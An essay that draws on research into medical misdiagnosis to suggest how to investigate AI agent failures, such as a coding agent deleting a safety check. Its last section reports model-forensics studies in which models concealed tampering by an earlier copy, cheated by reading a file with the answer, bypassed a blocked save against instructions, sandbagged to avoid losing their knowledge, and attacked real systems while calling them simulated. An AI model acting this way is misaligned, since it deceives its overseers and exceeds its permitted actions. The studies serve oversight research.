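The 21 doctors were generalists with a median of 12 years of experience, and they would normally refer many of these patients to specialists. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, partly because the published cases were available online. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The 20% figure is a poor estimate of how often a hospital would reach the right diagnosis, because it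 comes from generalists working alone and from memory on cases chosen for their difficulty.

The doctors also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table's figures for the models cover all 304. The models tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. Most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers don't explain it either.

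The comparison between o3 alone and the low-cost version of MAI-DxO is more relevant to choosing questions, since both use the same model. The low-cost version was slightly more accurate for less than a third of the cost. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a targeted test, for $795.

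The cheap question worked because the panel had put the right explanation on its list. The benchmark's pricing also helped, since it makes questions nearly free compared with scans. In an investigation of a coding agent, most of the cost is people's time, so a panel tuned to the benchmark's prices might ask too many questions.

The results don't show which version of MAI-DxO a hospital should use. Combining several panels costs $4,787 more per case than the low-cost version and adds 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That could be worth the money for a treatable cancer but not for an illness that gets better without treatment. Nori and colleagues measure only accuracy and the cost of testing, not the harm from a wrong diagnosis. Every patient in the benchmark was also ill, so it can't measure how often the system would find a disease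 in a healthy person, the equivalent of an AI investigator accusing an innocent agent.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent methods are meant to control when a model stops. In the procedure from *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a model receives clinical evidence piece by piece and after each piece either proposes a diagnosis or waits. A separate run of the model reviews every proposal, and a program checks that the quoted evidence appears word for word in the record. If no proposal passes before the evidence runs out, the case counts as unanswered. In *EviDx* (2026), the model chooses which data to retrieve and is instructed to finish only when key evidence supports the leading diagnosis. A company could easily require exact quotations from a transcript. This would prevent invented evidence, although a real quotation can still support the wrong conclusion.

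### Questions about broken machines

Diagnosing a machine fault from the owner's description is closer to investigating a coding agent. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) used 100 solved electrical, hydraulic and mechanical problems from technical forums. A simulated user answered questions using what the original poster had written before anyone found the solution.

The SIA system runs two diagnoses in parallel. One part interviews the user and makes its own diagnosis. Another keeps a list of possible causes with rough weights, which the interviewer can't see. If the two disagree, a third part looks for an observation that would tell their explanations apart. For example, if a water pump sometimes fails to start, the fault may be in the pressure switch or in the capacitor that helps the motor start. SIA can ask whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails. A hum suggests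 that power is reaching the motor, which counts against the switch. Even when the two parts agree, SIA keeps asking questions while there is a specific rival explanation it hasn't yet challenged.

The scores below measure how close the final diagnosis came to the reported solution. They include partial credit, so they aren't percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Average score out of 100 | Average number of questions |
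|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 67.3 | 0 |
| Up to five questions | 72.3 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning with questions as needed | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| Tree of Thoughts, which explores many lines of reasoning | 61.5 | 2.5 |
| SIA | 79.2 | 5.2 |

SIA led the next best method by 6.4 points, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. It also led that method by 6.2 and 7.7 points when Marozzo and Liò replaced the underlying model with two others, so chance is a less likely explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and graded the answers throughout, so anything it consistently missed could have affected every result.

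Tree of Thoughts listed an average of 21 causes per case and still did worse than answering immediately. The best cause on its list would have scored 84.0, so its main difficulty was choosing among them. SIA also scored below its best listed cause, which would have scored 89.2, but the gap was smaller. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because the user sometimes didn't have the observation needed to tell the causes apart.

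Marozzo and Liò also tested SIA with parts removed. Without the separate list of causes, the score fell to 72.8, and without the search for evidence against the leading cause, it fell to 74.0. Removing the updates to the weights reduced it only to 78.5. This is weak evidence against careful use of Bayes' rule, since the weights were not meant to be accurate probabilities and one answer could change the ratio between two causes by at most a factor of two. The results do suggest that an investigator without good estimates of error rates can still gain a lot by keeping a list of rival causes and looking for evidence against the leading one.

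In another test, Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong guess from the user to ten of the problems. SIA treats such guesses as causes to investigate, not as evidence. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and SIA chose the suggested cause in two cases. A developer who reports a deleted safety check will often have a theory too, such as that the agent "knew exactly what it was doing". The investigator should add that theory to the list without raising its probability, and ask what the developer saw.

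## How doctors misdiagnose, and what has helped

An investigator using the methods described so far must keep several explanations in mind and give each a sensible probability. Doctors train for years to do this and still get many diagnoses wrong. Researchers have counted these errors, looked for their causes and tested remedies, but they have done much less research of this kind on people who investigate AI failures.

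### How often diagnoses are wrong

The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defined a diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. It concluded that most people will experience at least one diagnostic error in their lives. Decades of autopsy research suggest that these errors contribute to about 10% of deaths.

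Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014) estimated in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* that 5.08% of American adults, about 12 million people, experience an outpatient diagnostic error each year. They counted cases where the evidence available at the time should have led to the right diagnosis, and left out diseases with unusual symptoms. Most of the estimate comes from a year of primary care visits by 81,483 patients. A computer search picked out visits where the patient unexpectedly needed more care within 14 days, and reviewers read a sample of the records.

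| What followed the visit | Errors in the records reviewed | Estimated errors in all such visits |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned hospital stay (1,086 visits) | 141 of 674 (20.9%) | 227 |
| Another unscheduled visit (14,777 visits) | 36 of 669 (5.4%) | 795 |
| Neither (193,810 visits) | 13 of 614 (2.1%) | 4,104 |

About 80% of the estimated errors come from the last row, which is based on only 13 cases. Because of sampling error in that row alone, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8% of adults. The search was still useful, because the error rate was about three times the background rate in the visits it picked out, and about ten times in those followed by an unplanned hospital stay. A company that investigates only the agent failures that led to complaints would also find errors efficiently, but it could miss most of them.

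Diagnostic error rates are higher among very ill hospital patients. *Diagnostic Errors Are Common in Seriously Ill Hospitalized Adults* (Colliver, 2024) describes a review of 2,428 patients at 29 American teaching hospitals who had died or been moved to intensive care. Two trained physicians read each record, and a third settled disagreements. They found errors in 550 cases (23%), and found that the errors harmed 436 patients and contributed to 121 of the 1,863 deaths. *New Research Identifies High Rates and Common Causes of Diagnostic Errors* (Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2024) reports the researchers' warning that this is not the general hospital rate, because every patient in the study had done badly.

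In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied randomly chosen patients from the general medical wards of five Swiss hospitals. They found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%). The errors harmed 43 patients, or about one in eight of all the patients studied. An American study of general medical patients found harmful errors in one in 14, according to HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024).

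Some researchers use insurance claims instead of reading medical records. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, studied 302,837 emergency admissions of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions, including stroke and heart attack. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home during the previous nine days, so it may have missed the condition. Because people also visit emergency departments for unrelated reasons, Lin and colleagues subtracted the background rate of such visits and estimated an error rate of 3.2%. The rate rose to 5.3% when they looked back 30 days, and it varied by condition, from 2.1% for one kind of bleeding in the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess.

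The broadest estimate, from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), is that missed or delayed diagnoses kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. The estimate starts from about 13.7 million new cases a year of major vascular events, infections and cancers. A missed or delayed diagnosis leads to death or permanent disability in an average of 4.4% of these cases, or roughly 600,000 people. These diseases account for about 76% of all such harm, so the total is higher. It leaves out people harmed by treatment for a disease they didn't have.

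Much of the variation in error rates comes from what researchers count and what they divide it by. Singh and colleagues found errors in 127 of 587 lung cancer cases, or 21.6%, but such errors affect only about 0.013% of adults each year. Rates also differ by disease, and Newman-Toker said in an interview for *Burden of harm from diagnostic error still high* that doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 17.5% of strokes. Even for a single disease, researchers can disagree about what an error is. Some studies covered by *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* count only a failure to recognise sepsis when the patient arrives, while others include placing the infection in the wrong part of the body. A company that publishes a rate of knowing disregard would also need to say whether it means a share of failures, of sessions or of agents.

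### How a first idea takes hold

Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka observed doctors as they questioned actors playing patients. They reported in 1978 that the doctors thought of a few hypotheses within the first minutes, then asked questions to test them. This is efficient, since nobody can ask everything, but doctors may never ask about a disease that isn't among their early hypotheses.

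Later experiments support this. In *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues (2017) found a strong association between family doctors' first impressions and their final diagnoses. The number of cancer-related questions the doctors asked explained 29% of this association. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney gave 84 family doctors a case that could have been either a heart problem or a muscular one. Although the heart problem could have killed the patient, 47 of the doctors (56%) gave only the muscular diagnosis.

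Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before adequately checking the alternatives. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) analysed 100 errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports, and premature closure was the most common single cause. Most errors had several causes, with an average of 5.9 in the 93 cases where the researchers found any fault. Organisational problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and problems in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74%.

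All 100 diagnoses in the study were wrong, so it can't show how much premature closure raises the risk of error. That would require a likelihood ratio, which compares how often doctors stop early in cases they get wrong with how often they do so in cases they get right. Doctors who stop early are often right, but stopping early is called premature closure only when the diagnosis is wrong.

Marx and colleagues found that doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all in 77% of the patients with errors, and had given too much weight to another diagnosis in 50%. One patient had a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed a common skin infection and also suspected a clot in the lung. When the patient's blood pressure fell during the night, they blamed the suspected clot. The cause was a rapidly spreading infection that destroys tissue, and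 the patient needed emergency surgery the next morning.

A favoured diagnosis can also change how doctors read new evidence. Kostopoulou, Russo, Keenan and colleagues (2012), in *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, gave 102 family doctors three cases with two possible diagnoses each. The first facts favoured one diagnosis, and the next few favoured neither. Another 36 doctors rated the same facts in random order, so they had no chance to form a view. The first group rated the neutral facts as significantly more supportive of the diagnosis they already favoured than the second group did.

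In the third case, the doctors then read facts that supported the other diagnosis, and 56% of those who had followed the opening facts stayed with their first choice. About half would have done so even if the order of the facts had made no difference, because the researchers had steered half the doctors towards each diagnosis. Doctors who distorted the neutral facts more were also more likely to stay with their first choice, which is better evidence that the order mattered.

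Small distortions can add up. Suppose an investigator gives knowing disregard a probability of 40%, then reads four passages that are equally likely under every explanation. If the investigator treats each passage as 1.5 times as likely under knowing disregard as under the other explanations, the probability rises to 77% when it should have stayed at 40%.

In a follow-up, researchers asked 139 family doctors to rate separately how well each fact supported each diagnosis. On average, the doctors didn't significantly exaggerate the support for their favourite, but they did underrate the support for its rival. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) later examined whether the separate scales might affect the distortion, so this result is less secure than the first. It still suggests that an investigator should ask how well each passage fits the less favoured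 explanations.

### Confidence and probability

Doctors could compensate for these errors if they knew when to doubt themselves. In one experiment, 118 American internists (specialists in adult medicine) correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier written cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence only fell from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so the cases that most needed another test could easily have gone without one.

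Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies of doctors, nurses and students. They found little evidence that confidence matched accuracy at any level of experience, with some studies finding too little confidence and others too much. But experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly.

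The methods in the earlier sections need numerical probabilities. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American primary care practitioners, mostly doctors, for the probability of a disease before a test and after each possible result. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research. The table gives the practitioners' median answers, with the correct values in brackets. The likelihood ratio is the one implied by each practitioner's own answers.

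| Condition and test | Before the test | After a positive result | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 4.8 (2.6) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 44 (13–33) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 21 (2.0–2.7) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 9 (9) |

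The practitioners overestimated every probability, but not always for the same reason. For the urinary infection, they gave the test the right weight but started from a prior that was far too high. For the exercise test, their prior was too high and they also gave the result too much weight. A correct update from their prior of 10% would have given at most 23%, but they estimated 70%.

They also answered a question that supplied all the numbers. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 people, the test will find the one who is ill and wrongly flag about 50 who are healthy, so a person who tests positive has a 2% chance of having the disease. Their median answer was 95%. The 414 family doctors in Istanbul surveyed in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* gave the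 same median answer, and they also overestimated the probability of disease in every clinical scenario.

A manager could make this mistake with Question B, the expert's review in the coding-agent example. With a prior of 10%, a flag raises the chance of knowing disregard to 47%. The manager might think the chance is 90% because the expert correctly clears 90% of transcripts without knowing disregard.

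These surveys may exaggerate how badly doctors decide. Just over half of the practitioners Morgan and colleagues surveyed were still in training, and participants' comments suggested that many don't normally think in probabilities. A doctor might estimate a probability badly and still treat the patient sensibly. But the errors probably affect some decisions, since 71% said they would give antibiotics to the patient with the positive urine culture, who very probably had no infection that needed treatment.

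### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, attributes many diagnostic errors to cognitive biases, which are systematic faults in quick, intuitive judgement. On this view, doctors should learn to recognise situations where bias is likely and deliberately reconsider their diagnosis. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues reply that slow, analytical thinking also causes errors, and that the main problem is lack of knowledge. In a trial published in 2014, they told some trainee doctors to work quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer, but both groups diagnosed about 45% of the cases correctly.

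Reviews of past errors don't settle this dispute. Graber and colleagues found that inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Gandhi, Kachalia and colleagues (2006), in *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, examined 181 errors from malpractice claims and found failures of judgement in 79% and of knowledge in 48%. The two reviews drew their cases from different sources, but failures of judgement and knowledge are also hard to tell apart. If a doctor never considered the correct disease, the record would look the same whether the doctor stopped thinking too soon or didn't know that the disease could look like that.

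Experiments can separate the two causes better because researchers control what the doctor sees. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* brings together five experiments with 265 trainee doctors. In one, some written cases contained a prominent detail that strongly suggested the wrong disease. The trainees diagnosed those cases significantly less accurately, so misleading details can cause errors.

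Knowledge seems to offer some protection against bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians who know less are more easily distracted by irrelevant details. In the 2012 experiment on neutral facts, doctors with more than ten years in practice distorted the facts less (an average score of 1.04 against 1.78). In 2020, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues reported that teaching trainees the features that distinguish similar diseases made them less likely to be misled by a recent case. Bias therefore probably does the most harm when doctors know less, and the two sides may be describing the same errors.

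This favours teaching AI investigators specific causes of failure over giving them general warnings about bias. An investigator who has never heard of a model mistaking a real event for a test won't list that as a possible explanation, however open-minded they are.

### Knowing how the case ended

Most evidence about premature closure comes from reviewers who already knew that the diagnosis was wrong. In 2017, Laura Zwaan and colleagues tested how this knowledge affects reviewers by asking physicians with an interest in diagnostic error to look for biases in written cases. They varied whether the ending implied that the diagnosis had been right or wrong. The physicians found about twice as many biases when the diagnosis seemed wrong, although the reasoning of the doctor in the case was the same. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present.

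*Possible, Probable, Sure, Wrong*, a commentary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), warns of substantial hindsight bias when people judge diagnostic errors. The malpractice reviewers in Gandhi and colleagues' study knew how each lawsuit had ended. Case reviews may therefore overstate the role of doctors' biases in cases that went badly, and they are a poor basis for deciding which bias to train against.

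Even deciding whether an error occurred is difficult. The two reviewers in the Swiss study agreed on 86% of patients, but mainly because they both saw no error in 279 of them. They agreed on an error in only 18 cases. Another 48 went to discussion, and 32 of those were judged to be errors, so the reviewers had at first disagreed about most of the errors in the study. After allowing for chance, their agreement was only 0.43 out of 1.

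*Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* avoids some of this difficulty by counting cases in which two diagnoses differ, without deciding whether anyone made an error. Differences are easier to measure than errors but less informative, because a diagnosis can reasonably change as new facts emerge.

An expert who reads the coding agent's transcript usually knows that the agent deleted the check and that the developer was unhappy. If this knowledge doubles the expert's false alarms, from 10% to 20% of innocent transcripts, the chance that a flagged transcript involves knowing disregard falls from 47% to 31%.

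A company can reduce this problem more easily than a hospital can. It could cut each transcript just before the agent acts, and mix in transcripts in which the agent kept the check. The expert would then judge whether the agent foresaw an objection without knowing what it did next. If the expert also flags many of the transcripts in which the agent kept the check, the flags are weaker evidence than they seemed.

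### Remedies on test cases

Most trials of remedies use written cases with known answers. In 2010, Mamede and colleagues found that trainees who had recently evaluated cases of a disease sometimes wrongly diagnosed it in patients with similar symptoms. The trainees' accuracy improved when the researchers had them list the findings for and against their first diagnosis, do the same for alternatives, and choose again.

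Structured reflection gives doctors a specific task, which may be why it did better than a general instruction to be careful. Teaching doctors about bias has a weaker record. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to recognise certain biases and deliberately look for alternative diagnoses. They reported in 2014 that these students did no better on test cases than other students.

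In a 2013 experiment by Taro Shimizu and colleagues, a list of possible diagnoses helped medical students with difficult cases, but a general checklist against bias didn't. A list may not help if it arrives too early, though. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports no significant benefit in three experiments that gave physicians such a list near the start of a case. When the list included the diagnosis a physician already thought most likely, the physician may have taken it as confirmation. Physicians who were very certain at the start asked for less information and changed their diagnosis less often, with or without the list.

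An AI investigator could therefore write down their own explanations first, then compare them with a standard list before reaching a conclusion. This order is a guess based on experiments with different groups of people, and nobody has tested it on AI failures.

Second opinions have produced some of the largest gains. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2019) used a computer to combine diagnoses that doctors and medical students had made for the same online cases. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine 85.6%. The members never discussed the cases, so they couldn't copy one another. A meeting in which a senior colleague speaks first might improve accuracy much less.

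The value of AI assistance depends on how doctors use it. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with their usual resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers than they gave. Today's models are much stronger, as the results on sequential diagnosis suggest, but they help only if doctors know when to follow them.

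### Remedies for patients

Success on written cases doesn't guarantee fewer errors in a clinic, where doctors have to find the relevant facts themselves and are often interrupted. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

In one of the larger studies in ordinary care, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI assistant at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The assistant checked clinicians' notes and warned of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the assistant. The two groups of patients didn't differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. Many minor illnesses get better even after a wrong diagnosis, so a tool can prevent errors without visibly changing patients' health.

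More testing doesn't reliably reduce misdiagnosis. Lin and colleagues report that efforts to catch more spinal abscesses led to more tests but not more accurate diagnoses. In 21 California emergency departments, doctors replaced some spinal taps with scans for patients with headaches, and the rates at which they missed meningitis and one kind of brain bleed didn't change.

Colliver describes work by researchers who estimated that eliminating problems with assessment and testing would reduce the risk of error by about 40%. The estimate comes from a statistical model, not a trial, and assumes hospitals could remove those problems completely. It shows where better methods might help most, but not which methods would work.

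The National Academies committee considered feedback on diagnostic accuracy essential for improvement, but found that very few health care organisations had a process for identifying errors. A doctor who hears nothing more about a patient may assume the diagnosis was right. Part of the support for feedback comes from general research on learning, so its effect on patients is less certain than it may seem.

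### Can people supply the numbers?

This is a serious objection to the calculations in earlier sections. If trained doctors misjudge the probabilities of common diseases, an investigator's guesses about a new kind of failure could be worse, and Bayes' rule will turn bad inputs into a precise but wrong answer.

Suppose an investigator puts the prior probability of knowing disregard at 10% when it is really 2%. An overestimate of this size would not have been unusual among the practitioners Morgan and colleagues studied. With the true prior, as shown earlier, even a flag from the expert doesn't justify suspension. But because the company uses the wrong prior, it pays for the review and suspends the agent after a flag. Its expected loss is 12.4, including the cost of the review, compared with 8.4 if it had added the guard instead. The error raises the expected loss by almost 50%, and the investigator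 can't detect it from the calculation.

The best reply is that other people can check a stated number. An investigator who says that knowing disregard "looks likely" may be just as mistaken, but nobody can measure by how much. If the company records the probabilities and later learns the true causes, it can correct them. Suppose the investigator's probabilities average about 10%, but only 2% of the cases turn out to involve knowing disregard. A simple correction is to multiply the investigator's odds by

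(0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90) = 0.18.

A stated probability of 30% then becomes about 7%.

The correction works only if the investigator errs consistently, and it can't recover differences between cases that the investigator failed to notice. The internists were almost as confident about the hard cases as about the easy ones, though they were right nearly ten times as often on the easy ones. Over equal numbers of easy and hard cases, they were right about 31% of the time. A corrected confidence of 31% would be right on average, but far too low for the easy cases and far too high for the hard ones.

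A company also needs to know the true causes to calculate the correction, so it still needs a reference standard. Agents with planted faults could provide one, although investigators might diagnose planted faults more accurately than real failures.

Calculation also removes errors in combining probabilities. The doctors who answered 95% instead of 2% had every number they needed, and a spreadsheet would have combined them correctly. A company can take the prior from its records and the error rates from tests of its reviewers, then have a computer do the multiplication. Investigators would then focus on finding explanations and judging whether the current case differs from those in the records. Where no good numbers exist, the company can try a range of priors and see whether the best action changes.

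### Doctors and AI investigators

Some of these errors don't depend on medicine, so they probably affect AI investigators too. Researchers have found that shoppers, auditors and salespeople tend to read neutral evidence as support for the option they already prefer. The effect varies in size and is unusually small in family doctors. AI investigators may therefore be more prone to it than the doctors in these experiments, but nobody can say by how much without testing them. Hindsight bias is also likely to affect them, since most investigations begin with a bad outcome.

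Doctors' error rates don't carry over to AI investigations, since they depend on particular diseases, tests and hospitals, and the direction of their errors might not carry over either. Doctors may overestimate the probability of disease partly because missing it seems worse than treating a healthy person. An engineer who built an agent might instead prefer to believe that it made an honest mistake. A company should compare its investigators' own estimates with known cases before correcting them. The medical results might suggest lowering every estimate of the probability of knowing disregard, but that could make investigators' errors worse if they already underestimate it.

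Misdiagnosis also results from how hospitals organise their work. Gandhi and colleagues found that doctors had failed to make a proper follow-up plan in 45% of the cases they studied, and that poor handovers between staff contributed to 20%. Companies have handovers too, but they can keep a complete transcript and return to it months later. A company that has paused an agent can also usually wait for a second opinion, whereas doctors often have to act before a patient gets worse.

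## What investigations of real AI failures have found

A company with a complete transcript can copy the agent and rerun the copy from any point in the transcript. Researchers in model forensics have built their methods on this, so most of their evidence comes from experiments on models rather than from questioning people.

### How a forensic investigation works

Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) describe the procedure in *Why did my model do that*. The investigator first lists possible motives by reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers) in many runs of the same task. For each motive, the investigator changes something in the instructions or surroundings, runs the model many more times, and checks whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model had that motive.

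In one case, DeepSeek R1 was taking a simple maths test when it found a note from an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the earlier copy had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. A form then asked whether R1 had noticed anything suspicious, and it concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. The researchers noticed R1 arguing in its chain of thought that it was the same model and should act consistently with the earlier copy. When they changed the culprit to a whistleblowing employee, the rate fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by half at most. Without reading the transcripts, few investigators would have listed consistency with a past self as a possible motive.

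The researchers also tested a more mundane explanation, that R1 thought the form's question didn't cover the note. They rewrote the note so that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood the question.

Nobody knows the model's true motive in these cases, so there is no reference standard. *Model Incrimination* relies instead on agreement between independent experiments. This is a reasonable but weaker substitute, because experiments with the same unnoticed flaw can agree and still be wrong.

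### Why a model warned investors

In another case, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues had Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, improve a company's email asking investors for money. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email, which the researchers call whistleblowing. It never did so when they replaced the review with harmless content. They then removed or weakened possible motives for adding the warning.

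| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Sentence about working unsupervised removed | 51% |
| Review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Several motives removed together | About 3% |

Ethical concern had the largest effect, but it wasn't the only cause. The model warned the recipient 88% of the time when the email went to the company's board, compared with 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If its only motive were to expose wrongdoing, it would presumably have warned the regulator more often than the board. The researchers concluded that the model was also trying to protect people who were about to make a financial decision.

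When the model had to justify its edits, its explanations were a poor guide to how much each cause mattered. The request was open-ended, so the model could endorse every reason, and it mentioned protecting investors in every run with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. When the researchers made it choose by asking it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees with the experiments.

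Some causes also had little visible effect until the researchers removed others. In the original set-up, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other motives, the same change reduced warnings from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tests one cause at a time can therefore dismiss a real one. If the coding agent still deletes the safety check after the company rewrites the vague instruction, that instruction may nevertheless have been one of several causes.

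### Shortcuts by Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking, a less capable model from the same company as Kimi K2.5, had to find a secret number by guessing. After each guess, a program reported whether the number was higher or lower, but 30% of these hints were wrong. The program's code showed which file held the number, and K2 Thinking cheated by reading that file in 76.8% of runs, compared with 6% for Kimi K2.5. When the hints were always right, K2 Thinking cheated in only 8.1% of runs, so it cheated mainly when the honest method was difficult.

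When the researchers asked K2 Thinking afterwards whether reading the file had been a legitimate solution, it defended its own conduct about 80% of the time, but it never defended the same conduct when they asked about it in the third person. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues see this as a degree of rationalisation. The comparison shows that the model could apply the rule to someone else, but not that it had the rule in mind when it opened the file, which would be necessary for knowing disregard.

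*Model Incrimination* takes up this question with another of the model's shortcuts. The model had to make a small change to a software library, but old errors in the code blocked it from saving its work. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the block, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. The researchers first tested whether this was deliberate. The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which is consistent with avoiding effort. When they described the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it seems to have understood what the task required.

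The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the developer would object. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work, expecting a model with something to hide to prefer a narrow review. It chose the narrow review no more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the work properly. This is only weak evidence of innocence, because the model may have recognised the test, misunderstood it, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. If a model that knew better would try to hide its work half the time and an innocent one never would, finding no cover-up would lower a 10% probability of knowing disregard only to about 5%. They concluded that the model had a real tendency to avoid effort, but they had limited confidence that it was unaware of going against the user's wishes.

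### A diagnosis of confusion that went too far

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 an arithmetic test and a document stating that if the model scored above 50%, its developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying it. R1 deliberately scored below the limit in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. When the researchers made the user's intentions clearer, without telling the models to do well, the rates fell to 4.2% and 0%. They concluded that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained both models' behaviour, although they were less sure about o3, whose full chain of thought they couldn't read.

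Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had studied o3 in a similar test and objected publicly. In Schoen's data, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when it had unrelated consequences. This was true even for some prompts without the sentence the investigators thought had confused the model. The investigators accepted that these data resolved their main objection to the earlier study. They said they regretted wording their conclusion about o3 so strongly, but they remained confident about R1.

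Schoen also argued that researchers can nearly always find some edit that makes bad behaviour disappear. The investigators replied that they hadn't searched for one, because they had designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged. That answers Schoen's objection, but a clearer request might restrain a model that wanted to be deployed as well as one that was confused. Schoen's comparison separates these two explanations better because it keeps the wording the same and changes only the consequence, and a confused model has no obvious reason to single out threats to itself.

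### Anthropic's first diagnosis and its revision

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their chain of thought that the internet was a simulation, which Anthropic took as a sign that they believed it.

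In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation after studying the three incidents in more depth. It had also found a fourth, which it examined only briefly. It now diagnosed two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

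The July diagnosis relied on evidence that would look much the same under either explanation. Suppose a model that sincerely believes it is in a simulation states this belief 95% of the time, and a model making excuses makes the same claim 80% of the time. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If the model repeats it ten times and the investigator treats each repetition as independent, the combined ratio appears to be 5.6. But the repetitions all come from one line of reasoning, so they add very little evidence.

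### The tests behind the revision

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise a real system. It showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident, such as a reply from a website, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions. This comparison slightly exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model made no comment either way in 27% of cases. The difference is still very large, because the original model called the evidence simulated in 72% of cases.

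The next test used resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the evidence before it. The company added signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate information, just before the model committed to its harmful plan. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. Its actions hardly changed, and it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs.

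A plain statement that the system was on the public internet had a much stronger effect. The model never took the original action after reading that statement, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

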